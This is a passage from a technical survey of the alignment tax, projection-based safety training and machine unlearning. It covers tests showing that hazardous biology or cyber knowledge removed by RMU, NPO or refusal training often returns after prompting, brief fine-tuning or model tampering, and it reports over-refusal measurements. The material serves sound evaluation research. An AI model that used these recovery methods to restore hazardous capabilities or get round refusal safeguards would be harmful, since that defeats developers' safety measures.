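| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0 → 81.0 → 94.5 | 2.8 → 0.8 → 1.2 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0 → 100.0 → 97.0 | 2.8 → 15.6 → 4.0 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0 → 99.5 → 91.5 | 2.0 → 4.4 → 1.2 |
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0 → 75.5 → 84.0 | 8.0 → 3.6 → 5.6 |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5 → 84.5 → 87.5 | 7.6 → 4.4 → 6.8 |
| Llama, MedQA | 87.5 → 79.0 → 84.0 | 7.6 → 4.0 → 5.2 |

Fine-tuning made the Llama models refuse fewer harmful prompts, and the repair reversed most of that. But fine-tuning had also reduced their over-refusal, an improvement that the repair also partly reversed. The Qwen model trained on medical questions refused more harmful prompts after fine-tuning, but after the repair it refused fewer than the original model did.

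Both original models were already safety-tuned, and the fine-tuning data was harmless, so moving back towards the original usually meant moving towards safety. If a developer removes hazardous knowledge from a model and then runs the repair because mathematics has suffered, the original is the hazardous model, and moving back towards it could restore that knowledge. Abro and Tahir's main experiments include no case like this.

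Abro and Tahir's theory suggests that the effect of their repair would depend on how the removal changed the weights. If the removal made a few strong, organised changes and the damage to mathematics was mostly noise, the repair would restore the mathematics and leave the hazardous knowledge out, as the developer wants. If the removal consisted of many weak changes, the repair would delete them and the knowledge could return. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that their method deletes weak patterns regardless of their meaning. Weight averaging is riskier in one respect, because it partly reverses every change, strong or weak.

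Their scoring could also hide the problem. It counts any fall of three points or more on the other tests as damage, so if a virology test were among them, a repair that brought back the hazardous knowledge would earn a higher recovery score. A developer can avoid this by treating the low virology score as part of the new task, which the repair has to preserve. With little effort, a developer could also find out what comes back by running the repair on a model after unlearning, then testing hazardous biology, introductory virology and mathematics separately.

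Outsiders gain little from this kind of repair because it requires the original weights, and anyone who has those already has the hazardous model. The more realistic risk is that a developer accidentally restores the hazardous knowledge while fixing something else, then releases the model based on tests it passed before the repair.

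## Restricting changes to directions that spare chosen skills

A preservation penalty discourages change but doesn't prevent it, so training with a large enough safety reward can still damage the model's mathematical ability. Projection methods remove the part of each change that would disturb a chosen set of skills and keep the rest. How well they work depends on whether the protected skills and the behaviour to be changed use different directions inside the model.

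### Skills as directions

One way to picture a token's activations at a given layer is as a point in space. A list of two numbers marks a point on a flat page, and a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an input about the Matterhorn would produce activations that lie far along the directions for "tallness" and "peak". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a sum:

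activations = vector for concept 1 + vector for concept 2 + … + vector for concept n

The inner product measures how far a set of activations lies along a direction. For two directions of length 1, it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A skill such as algebra is more complicated than a concept such as tallness. One way to give it a direction is to find the small shift in the activations that would raise the model's algebra score fastest. This direction may differ between layers or sets of algebra questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that claims about such directions are well defined only for a specific model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset.

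### Deleting part of an update

A layer multiplies the activations it receives by a grid of weights. Suppose it receives only two numbers, x and y, and a safety update would change its output by 0.5x + 0.2y. Mathematics problems produce the activations (4, 0) and hazardous text produces (3, 5), so the update would change the output by 2 on mathematics and by 2.5 on hazardous text.

The mathematics text lies entirely along the x direction. Projection removes the update's response to x and leaves 0.2y, which changes the output by 0 on mathematics text and by 1 on hazardous text. Further training could raise 0.2y to 0.5y, which would restore the full effect on hazardous text without affecting mathematics.

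If hazardous text instead produced (6, 0), no permitted update could affect it. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that no permitted update can change the activations on the forget set when they lie wholly within the protected directions.

Real text uses almost every direction at least a little, so protecting all of them would block every update. Researchers instead protect the directions that the chosen text uses most and treat the others as free. The free directions form an approximate "null space", which gives null-space methods their name. When Wang and colleagues made the cutoff between protected and free directions ten times stricter in a test on biographies of invented authors, the model forgot less, but its other knowledge was hardly any better preserved.

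### Orthogonal gradient projection

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues apply projection to the weights themselves. A gradient is a direction too, the one in which a loss rises fastest. Their method works like this:

1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability to protect. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on a batch from each set.
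3. Convert these gradients into directions u₁ and u₂, which have length 1 and are at right angles. If one gradient nearly duplicates the other, drop it.
4. Compute the safety gradient g and subtract its components along the protected directions, which leaves g − ⟨g, u₁⟩u₁ − ⟨g, u₂⟩u₂.
5. Move the weights a small step against the result, then return to step 4. Recompute the protected directions every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning, or every 5 in direct preference optimisation.

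In a model with three weights, suppose u₁ is (1, 0, 0), u₂ is (0, 1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−3, 4, 2). Removing the gradient's components along u₁ and u₂ gives the corrected gradient, (0, 0, 2). A real model has billions of weights, so safety training can still change them in nearly all directions when two are protected.

Sun and colleagues prove that the corrected gradient improves safety as fast as possible among steps that leave the two reference losses unchanged. This guarantee holds only for very small steps, as with SAVeR². *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a related method for repeated unlearning requests.

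SAVeR² applies its correction only when the safety gradient would make reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues always apply theirs, so it also removes any part of a safety step that would have made the model more helpful or truthful.

The team trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation. The table shows scores in percent. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), WildChat measures refusals of toxic requests, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts.

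| | Qwen, original | Qwen, safety-tuned | Qwen, with projection | Llama, original | Llama, safety-tuned | Llama, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

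Projection most clearly helped with instruction following, where it prevented nearly all of Qwen's 12-point loss and more than half of Llama's 24-point loss. Qwen stayed about as safe, but Llama's refusal rate on toxic requests was 14 points lower. Qwen's MMLU score was also lower with projection than without it.

Sun and colleagues summarise the Qwen results as a rise in "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure averages the percentage change from the original model across ten tests, four of which measure safety. SimpleQA has a large influence because the original model scored only 3.33% on it, so a rise of 2.5 points counts as 75%. That test accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. The individual scores, which Sun and colleagues also advise readers to consider, support the narrower conclusion that projection preserved instruction following much better than general knowledge.

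The choice of examples also affects what survives. When the team used only direct preference optimisation on Qwen, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.6% without projection, 1.9% when they protected only helpfulness, and 3.2% when they protected only truthfulness. But in supervised fine-tuning, 200 school mathematics problems preserved the score almost as well as the usual two sets (3.4% against 3.6%). Mathematics problems contain no obscure facts, so the protected direction must represent something broader than the skill tested by the examples. It might be the habit of committing to an answer, in which case safety tuning had changed that habit without erasing the facts.

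The directions also go out of date. When the team computed them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.5%, no better than without projection. Recomputing them raised the time for supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, still less than the 4 hours 5 minutes it took with general data mixed in instead.

### Protecting activations

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) protected many more directions. They ran 1,000 common-sense, mathematics and programming problems through a model and recorded the activations entering each layer. They then used reinforcement learning to make the model safer, projecting every update onto the directions these problems hardly used.

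The share of harmful HarmBench prompts that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and none of the model's seven general scores fell by more than 0.1 points. For Llama3-8B, the share fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the model's largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions.

Niu and colleagues also compared projection with a KL penalty. Without either, training made the models safe but badly damaged their general abilities. The KL penalty limited the damage but also undid much of the safety gain. Projection did well on both safety and general abilities. However, increasing the number of general problems used to choose the protected directions improved general scores but made the models less safe.

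These experiments change a model's disposition to refuse. Removing knowledge is harder because the target and protected knowledge may depend on the same activations. Wang and colleagues used projection while pushing Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous text away from those that support the original answers. The average score on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 35.4%. Accuracy on MMLU, where they focused on subjects close to the hazardous ones, also fell, from 60.8% to 48.7%. In their comparison, RMU removed about as much hazardous knowledge and left MMLU accuracy at 42.4%, though other teams have got much better results with RMU. *KUDA* (2026) loosens the projection because a strict one prevents thorough removal when the two kinds of knowledge overlap.

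### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* tries projection where the overlap is greatest. It protects harmless questions from ConceptGuard, each of which has a hazardous counterpart about the same concept. The aim is to protect the knowledge next to the target, which general text may leave exposed. The method, OBU, has four steps:

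1. Run 2,076 harmless questions through the model and record the activations entering one component of each layer in the last quarter of the network.
2. Find the smallest set of directions that accounts for 95% of the activations' total squared length.
3. Build a projector, P, that deletes those directions and leaves the others unchanged.
4. Change the weights so that the change acts only on what passes through P.

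There are two versions of the last step. In the first, a LoRA adapter learns to predict 800 passages of hazardous cybersecurity text badly, and everything it receives goes through P first. The second needs no training. It finds the main directions of the activations on hazardous text, builds a projector H that keeps only those, and edits the weights W directly:

new W = W − W·H·P

If an activation lies entirely within the protected directions, P maps it to zero, so the layer's output stays the same. This guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5% of the squared length.

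In a check with 100 harmless questions, the protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions. The paper treats the other 92% as room for unlearning, but the check doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge lies there.

The table gives results for three small open models, in percent. WMDP-Cyber is the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where guessing would score 25%. The last column shows how many of 519 new hazardous requests the model answered.

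| | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Hazardous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 41.1 | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| Gemma, trained adapter | 40.6 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemma, direct edit | 39.1 | 54.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 49.3 | 73.9 | 22.5 |
| Qwen, trained adapter | 48.0 | 72.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, direct edit | 48.2 | 73.2 | 22.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, original | 38.4 | 52.4 | 78.0 |
| Granite, trained adapter | 28.1 | 32.3 | 66.9 |
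| Granite, direct edit | 31.5 | 41.1 | 73.2 |

The trained adapter cut the share of hazardous requests that Qwen answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, and Qwen still answered every harmless counterpart. Projection may not account for most of this drop, though. In a separate run, the share fell from 17.9% to 1.5% with the projected adapter and to 4.2% with an adapter trained without projection, and neither made the model refuse more harmless questions. The projected adapter also lowered Qwen's WMDP-Cyber score by only 1.3 points, so the model kept nearly all of the knowledge the test measures. The paper acknowledges that the adapter mainly steers the model towards refusing. A fourth model, SmolLM3-3B, refused almost nothing before or after the change, probably because it had no existing tendency to refuse that the adapter could strengthen.

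The direct edit removed little from Gemma. Its WMDP-Cyber score fell by 2.1 points, from 41.1% to 39.1%, while its MMLU score fell by 2.6 points. The edited model also answered more hazardous requests than before. Protecting fewer directions, enough to cover 90% of the squared length, lowered WMDP-Cyber to 35.0% but also lowered MMLU to 49.6%. Protecting enough to cover 99% kept MMLU at 56.5% but left WMDP-Cyber at 40.1%.

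Granite lost the most hazardous knowledge, but the loss was barely selective. The trained adapter removed 77% of Granite's advantage over guessing on WMDP-Cyber and 73% on MMLU.

The paper reports at least 99.6% "accuracy" on harmless questions for nearly every version, including this one. This measures only whether the model answered instead of refusing. Granite answered 99.8% of the harmless questions after losing 20 points on MMLU, so a high score doesn't show that the answers were right.

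Two further tests on Qwen suggest that the adapter suppressed the capability. In the separate run, the share of hazardous requests Qwen answered rose from 1.5% to 15.8% when the prompt began with one harmless question and its answer. The paper also reports that 100 steps of training on hazardous text did not restore the lost knowledge, but only about 1.2 points (23 of 1,987 questions) had been lost, so there was little to recover.

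### A geometric theory of the alignment tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, uses the same geometry to ask how large the tax has to be. At one layer of a model, let v be the direction that increases safety and c the direction that increases some capability, both of length 1. Alignment training shifts the activations by δ. The length of δ can't exceed a budget B, which stands in for a KL penalty. Then

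- safety gain = ⟨v, δ⟩
- capability change = ⟨c, δ⟩

Young defines the tax rate, τ, as the squared length of the part of the safety direction v that lies in the span of the protected capabilities' directions. It is 0 if v is at right angles to all of them and 1 if v lies entirely within their span. For a single capability with direction c, τ is cos²α, where α is the angle between v and c.

The trade-off curve gives the largest possible safety gain S for a chosen capability change C:

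S = C·cos α + sin α·√(B² − C²)

Suppose the budget is 1 and the cosine is −0.3, so improving safety tends to reduce the capability. The tax rate is 0.09. Using the whole budget for safety gives a safety gain of 1 and reduces the capability by 0.3 units. Protecting the capability completely means setting C to 0, which lowers the safety gain by 4.6%, to √(1 − 0.09), or 0.954.

| Capability change | Largest safety gain |
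|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.000 |
| −0.2 | 0.995 |
| −0.1 | 0.979 |
| 0 | 0.954 |
| +0.1 | 0.919 |

The first part of the protection sacrifices the least safety. The developer can avoid a third of the capability loss by giving up only 0.5% of the safety gain. These units measure small shifts in activations, so a loss of 0.3 units doesn't mean 0.3 points lost on a benchmark.

With several protected capabilities, the largest safety gain that leaves them all unchanged is B·√(1 − τ). If the cosine with even one of them is −0.9, this gain is at most 0.436 of the budget, so fully protecting them all means losing more than half of the safety gain.

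Young splits the tax rate into two parts:

τ = irreducible part + packing part

The packing part arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features must overlap slightly. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so m unrelated capabilities add about m/d to the tax rate. For 100 capabilities, that is about 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.006 in one with 16,384. The packing part therefore shrinks as models grow, unless m grows as fast as d.

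The irreducible part comes from overlap in the tasks themselves. A capability whose cosine with safety is −0.3 because of this overlap adds 0.09 at any model size. Young suggests persuasive writing may be such a capability, because persuasion and manipulation both require modelling the reader's beliefs and anticipating objections. Advanced chemistry may be another, because the knowledge that helps a chemist can also help someone make a dangerous compound.

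### Costs, benefits and the list of capabilities

Squaring the cosine discards its sign, so the tax rate doesn't show whether a safety step lowers or raises the capability. If the cosine were +0.3, the full safety step would raise the capability by 0.3 units, yet the tax rate would still be 0.09. A developer who then held the capability exactly constant would lose both that improvement and 4.6% of the safety gain.

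The trade-off curve does keep the sign, and Young derives a negative tax from the same geometry. But Young also describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which a gain in safety brings an almost equal loss of capability. At an angle of zero the formula becomes S = C, so safety and capability rise together, and the one-for-one loss occurs at 180 degrees. Reporting the cosine itself would avoid the confusion, and a rule that forbids only losses, like the correction in SAVeR², would let the model keep the benefits.

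The result also depends on which capabilities people choose to protect. Suppose safety means only that a model lacks a certain hazardous skill. The safety direction is then the opposite of the skill's direction, and their cosine is −1. If the skill is on the protected list, the tax rate is 1 and the permitted safety gain is B·√(1 − 1), or zero. Taking the skill off the list can make nearly the whole gain available, although the model has not changed.

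Protecting contested capabilities has a similar but less extreme effect. Suppose mathematics has a cosine of −0.3 with safety, expert virology has −0.8, and the two are at right angles. Protecting only mathematics allows 95% of the full safety gain. Protecting both gives a tax rate of 0.09 + 0.64, or 0.73, and allows only 52%. The calculation shows how much of the safety gain a developer would give up to protect vaccine researchers' skills, but not whether to protect them. Young says that the theory takes the safety direction as given and can't show whether it is the right one. The theory also takes the list of capabilities as given and can't show whether that list is right.

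Safety may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, with some pairs nearly orthogonal. Training a model to refuse one kind of request could therefore reduce its mathematical ability more than training it to refuse another. However, steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so a single direction may still describe the behaviour fairly well.

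Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, offer stronger evidence against a clean separation. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Deleting these directions from the update hurt mathematics more than deleting random ones, without reducing harmfulness any faster. They found no direction specific to safety in any of their experiments on five models. This doesn't contradict Niu and colleagues' results, because Niu and colleagues' method needs only some directions that the protected tasks don't use.

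Young shows that the theory is consistent with several earlier experiments, but acknowledges that the fit is retrospective and that many other theories would fit them too. Parts of the fit are also loose. Young attributes the exceptions in Niu and colleagues' results to mathematics and coding, but Llama's largest loss was in following instructions, and its scores on GSM8K and the programming test rose slightly. Young also suggests that reasoning suffers most from safety training because it shares machinery with safety, but Xie and colleagues prevented most of that loss in some cases just by rewriting the safety data. The theory describes the smallest possible loss, so it can't be used to determine how much of a measured loss came from poor training data.

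Its predictions have not yet been tested. Young proposes measuring the cosines before safety training, using them to forecast which scores will fall, and comparing the forecast with the results. A second test would track the tax on each task across models of increasing size. If the tax shrinks, that would suggest packing, while levelling off would suggest an irreducible overlap. Levelling off wouldn't show that the loss was unwanted, because the tax would follow the same pattern if training had successfully removed knowledge of dangerous viruses from every model in the series.

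## Tests that tell removal, suppression and damage apart

A developer can use a series of tests, starting with the cheapest, to find out whether a lost capability is gone or only hidden.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Score each subject separately | Only target subjects fell | A selective change, though the target may only be suppressed |
| | Protected subjects fell too | Spillover |
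| Ask matched harmful and harmless questions | Only the harmful ones fail | A new disposition to refuse |
| | Both fail | Missing or suppressed knowledge, or over-refusal |
| Ask for the same fact in several formats | Some formats still work | The knowledge is still there |
| Put solved examples in the prompt | The score recovers | The model still has the skill but needs help to use it |
| Retrain briefly, and do the same to a model that never learned the target | The treated model improves much faster | Suppression |
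| | Both improve at about the same rate | Removal, if the test is strong enough |

Only the first test is relevant to what the developer intended, because it uses the lists of target and protected subjects that the developer drew up beforehand. The other tests show what happened to the capability.

Matched questions are most useful when both halves of a pair need the same facts. If a model correctly answers 5 of 100 harmful questions about viruses but 90 of their 100 harmless counterparts, it must still have the facts. If it correctly answers only 10 of the harmless ones, the developer should look at the 90 failures. If most are refusals, the model is over-refusing, which needs its own tests. If most are wrong answers, the model has lost the facts or can't reach them, and the later tests can help to distinguish the two.

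### Recognising a fact without stating it

Proud and Fram tested unlearning on public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, using harmless facts and skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones. In one experiment, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" and to give a plausible wrong place name if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions.

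The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the treated models to judge each one with a yes or no. The treated models had kept nearly all of the knowledge that they refused to state. When the right answer was among the suggestions, they picked it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

However, an attacker would have gained nothing from this. Over all 159 questions, including those where the right answer wasn't among the suggestions, the treated models were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the small model's own majority answer.

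Proud and Fram found a similar gap after applying RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on the target topic, to geography. In the eight runs that edited the deepest layer tested, the models ranked the true answer as the most likely completion for only 47% to 60% of the facts. When asked yes-or-no questions, the models still identified the true answer every time, so the edits had left the facts in place. All 24 RMU settings that Proud and Fram tried also damaged other behaviour by more than the limits they had set.

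A third experiment used invented facts about film directors. The researchers trained models to refuse questions about these facts, added a defence meant to mislead anyone trying to remove the refusals, and then removed the refusals. The five resulting models named the right director for between 0% and 46% of the films, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. Yet they ranked the right director first among four names 94% to 99% of the time. This gap is less certain than it looks, because the two measures used different questions and the researchers kept only attacks that left recognition at 90% or more.

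A model that can only recognise an answer is less useful to an attacker than one that can recall it, because someone has to supply the answer first. But recognition is good evidence that the fact is still in the weights, and retraining may restore recall.

### Can prompting separate a tax from forgetting?

Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for telling whether a lost skill was suppressed or destroyed. Catastrophic forgetting destroys a skill by overwriting the weights that held it, while an alignment tax only suppresses it. The loss was an alignment tax if careful prompting or a few examples restore the skill, and catastrophic forgetting if even many examples can't.

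If a prompt restores a skill without giving away the answers, the model must still have had the skill. But the recovery doesn't show why the skill disappeared, because prompts can also restore skills that seemed forgotten. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, brought back abilities that models had apparently lost through ordinary training on new data.

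Prompts can also restore knowledge that researchers have tried to erase. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and then asked them to reconsider. One version of Llama-3-8B had been trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the target answers less likely than they were in the original model. On reconsidering, its accuracy on biology rose from 24.9% to 47.8%, although the user had given it no information. The original model scored 66.9% at first and 65.5% on reconsidering. In Llama, even an earlier conversation on an unrelated subject brought back some of the lost answers.

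Three of the unlearned models started with exactly the same score, 24.90%, which suggests that each gave the same letter for nearly every question. Giving the same letter is a change in how a model answers, and is only weak evidence of what it knows.

In another version of the test, Pan and Wang told the model when it was wrong and stopped it from choosing the same option again. This feedback gives the model information, so guessing would get 50% right in total, with 25% on the first try and a third of the remaining 75% on the second. The NPO model reached 70%. On the questions it first got wrong, it picked the right answer from the remaining three options 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

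RMU held up much better. Llama's accuracy stayed at about 27% when it reconsidered. Pan and Wang suspect the model had become rigid rather than ignorant, because it changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, while the original model changed nearly all of its own. But rigidity can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers ruled out its first answer, the RMU model chose correctly 37% of the time, barely better than guessing.

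It would be premature to conclude that this model has forgotten, even though it meets Roitman's rule. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) show why in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to the same Llama model, again targeting hazardous biology, and tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five used only prompts and six changed the model's weights or activations. The table shows four of the unlearning methods. Scores are percentages, except for the conversation test, which is out of 10.

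| | WMDP biology | After the best prompt | After the best change to the model | MMLU | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, removed 44 points. The best prompt recovered only two of them, but changing the model recovered 40. A developer who tried only prompts would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

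The summary score that Che and colleagues use has the same blind spot:

unlearning score = (loss on the target − loss of general ability) ÷ (original target score − score from guessing)

Representation rerouting lowered the target score by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so it gets (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96. This is the best score of the eight, but the formula uses the target score from before any attempt at recovery, so it doesn't account for the effect being almost completely reversible.

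Other researchers don't separate the alignment tax from forgetting as Roitman does. Lin and colleagues treat the tax as a kind of forgetting, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as the drop in average benchmark scores after alignment, which other papers call the tax. Roitman's rule also ignores the developer's intention. If a prompt restores a hazardous skill that the developer meant to remove, the rule labels the loss an alignment tax, although the developer has a failed removal to fix.

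### What brief retraining shows

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo the unlearning methods they tested. Some of their retraining used text about the target topic, which could have taught the model the knowledge afresh, so the result may not show that the knowledge was only suppressed. Deeb and Roger (2024) had already identified this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* To judge whether knowledge returns quickly, we need to know how long a model that never had it would take to learn it.

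Deeb and Roger start from an exact definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been 1949 instead, and a model had learned that date and then unlearned it. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should contain no clue about which date the model once knew. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about the other.

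Nobody can directly compute whether unlearned facts remain in a large model's weights, so researchers use a practical substitute. They collect independent facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and train the model to unlearn them all. Then they retrain it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining facts give no clues to the held-out ones, so if the model recalls the held-out facts, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

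The team tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that had left the model's other knowledge mostly intact, so most of the knowledge was only hidden. This rate slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing on four-choice questions already scores 25%. For example, if the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model recovered to 61.6%, the rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

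Two further experiments show that the method works. In one, Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays reached at most 31.2%, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about them. In the other, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then hid them by running the unlearning on only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

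Facts that a model has learned recently seem easier to remove. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. The original model can't have scored over 100%, so these two unlearned models scored below 35%, close to the 31.2% of a model that had never seen the birthdays. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

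Heavy damage to a model doesn't show that unlearning has removed the target knowledge. When Deeb and Roger ran RMU so hard that accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the historical dates.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. They tried to make a network forget unusual photographs of aeroplanes. Its accuracy on these photographs fell to about 50%, then rose to nearly 100% after further training on other photographs alone. A network retrained without the unusual photographs also started at 50%, because it could recognise about half of them from other aeroplanes, but it stayed there after the same further training. With typical aeroplanes, the two kinds of network behaved alike, presumably because a network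 can recognise an ordinary aeroplane without having been trained on that particular photograph.

Training on unrelated text doesn't always bring back suppressed knowledge. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret returned after one to three steps of training on the secret, but not after 50 steps of training on unrelated text. A simple classifier could detect the secret in the model's activations throughout. A developer who had retrained only on unrelated text would have wrongly concluded that the secret was gone.

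The results of these tests don't depend on whether the developer intended the loss. Suppose one model can no longer write Perl because the developer tried to remove that skill, and another has lost its ability to do mathematics because of poorly designed safety data. If a few examples restore both skills, both were only suppressed, so the Perl removal failed and the damage to mathematics is easy to repair. If neither skill returns, the Perl removal succeeded, but the loss of mathematics is a serious problem.

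### Trying to remove a programming language

Deeb and Roger's method suits facts better than skills, because a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces. Proud and Fram tested a skill more directly. They had Qwen3-8B write four Perl programs for each of 33 problems and ran them. They also checked that the model could still program in Python and Bash and predict ordinary text, within the limits set by their two-part success criterion.

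In one run, the researchers applied RMU to all 36 layers. The share of working Perl programs started at 93.9% and fell slowly to 45.5% by step 367. Six steps later, it was 11.4%. The fall was even more abrupt with RepNoise, which pushes the model's activations on the target towards random noise. In each of eight runs, the model had lost 55% to 64% of its original Perl performance before a single training step, and 76% to 93% after it. Later in training, performance in Bash fell by 20 to 25 points, twice what the researchers allowed. A developer using either method would find it hard to stop training in time.

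The probability the model gave to correct code was a poor warning sign of lost skill. When that probability had fallen by a set amount, RepNoise had destroyed most of the model's ability to write working Perl, while NPO had reduced it by only 8% to 15%. Since the same change in how well a model predicts text can accompany very different losses of skill, this result also counts against another of Roitman's suggestions, that a jump in perplexity on old text indicates forgetting and a stable perplexity indicates an alignment tax.

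Editing fewer layers made the decline more gradual. Proud and Fram looked for points in training at which a model had lost about half of its Perl performance without exceeding any of the damage limits. When they edited a single layer, they found such a point in all five runs. With three or more layers, they found one in at most two of five. But after retraining on just eight examples, all five single-layer models regained at least half of the performance they had lost.

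Even this overstates how well the narrow edits worked. The researchers chose the layer and the stopping points after seeing results, and the model can still solve nearly half the Perl problems it used to solve, so the edits weakened its Perl ability but did not remove it.

Stopping the broad edits during training was no easier. In three of five new runs, the model lost too much of its Bash ability before it had lost enough Perl. The same happened in all five runs that added Bash examples to the retain set, the text that training protects. Including a neighbouring skill in the retain set may therefore not be enough to preserve it. The two sets of runs also differed in other ways, so they don't show that the extra examples made the damage worse.

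Film facts were easier to remove cleanly than Perl, and every choice of layers worked in at least two of five runs. This may be because one director's films have less in common with another's than Perl has with Bash. Dangerous virology is probably more like Perl, since it shares so much with vaccine research.

### Rounding, and looking for the right weights

Saving a model can also undo some of the removal measured during training. Training usually stores each weight with 32 bits, but developers often release models with 16 bits per weight, and the rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In early Perl runs with two gentle unlearning methods, the drop in the probability of correct code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved models than during training.

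Rounding can also hide recovery. After Proud and Fram's gentlest retraining, 82% of the regained Perl performance disappeared in the 16-bit version. Almost all of the effect of stronger retraining survived rounding, so rounding does not reliably prevent recovery. But a tester who checks only the gentlest retraining in the 16-bit version could mistake a suppressed skill for a removed one.

Proud and Fram also tried four ways of finding the weights or internal features that hold a piece of knowledge before changing anything. None clearly beat editing without looking first:

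- One method couldn't suppress facts without harming others, even on the facts used to tune it.
- Another lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage neighbouring facts. Ordinary RMU removed about 70 points, though the researchers didn't check its side effects at that depth.
- A method that edits selected features resisted recovery better than RMU. However, several edits to randomly chosen features resisted it too, so the careful selection may not have mattered.
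- In a 67-million-parameter model, they reset the numbers that represent 140 names, and recall of facts about those names fell to 6%. Copying the numbers from another model raised it to 82%.

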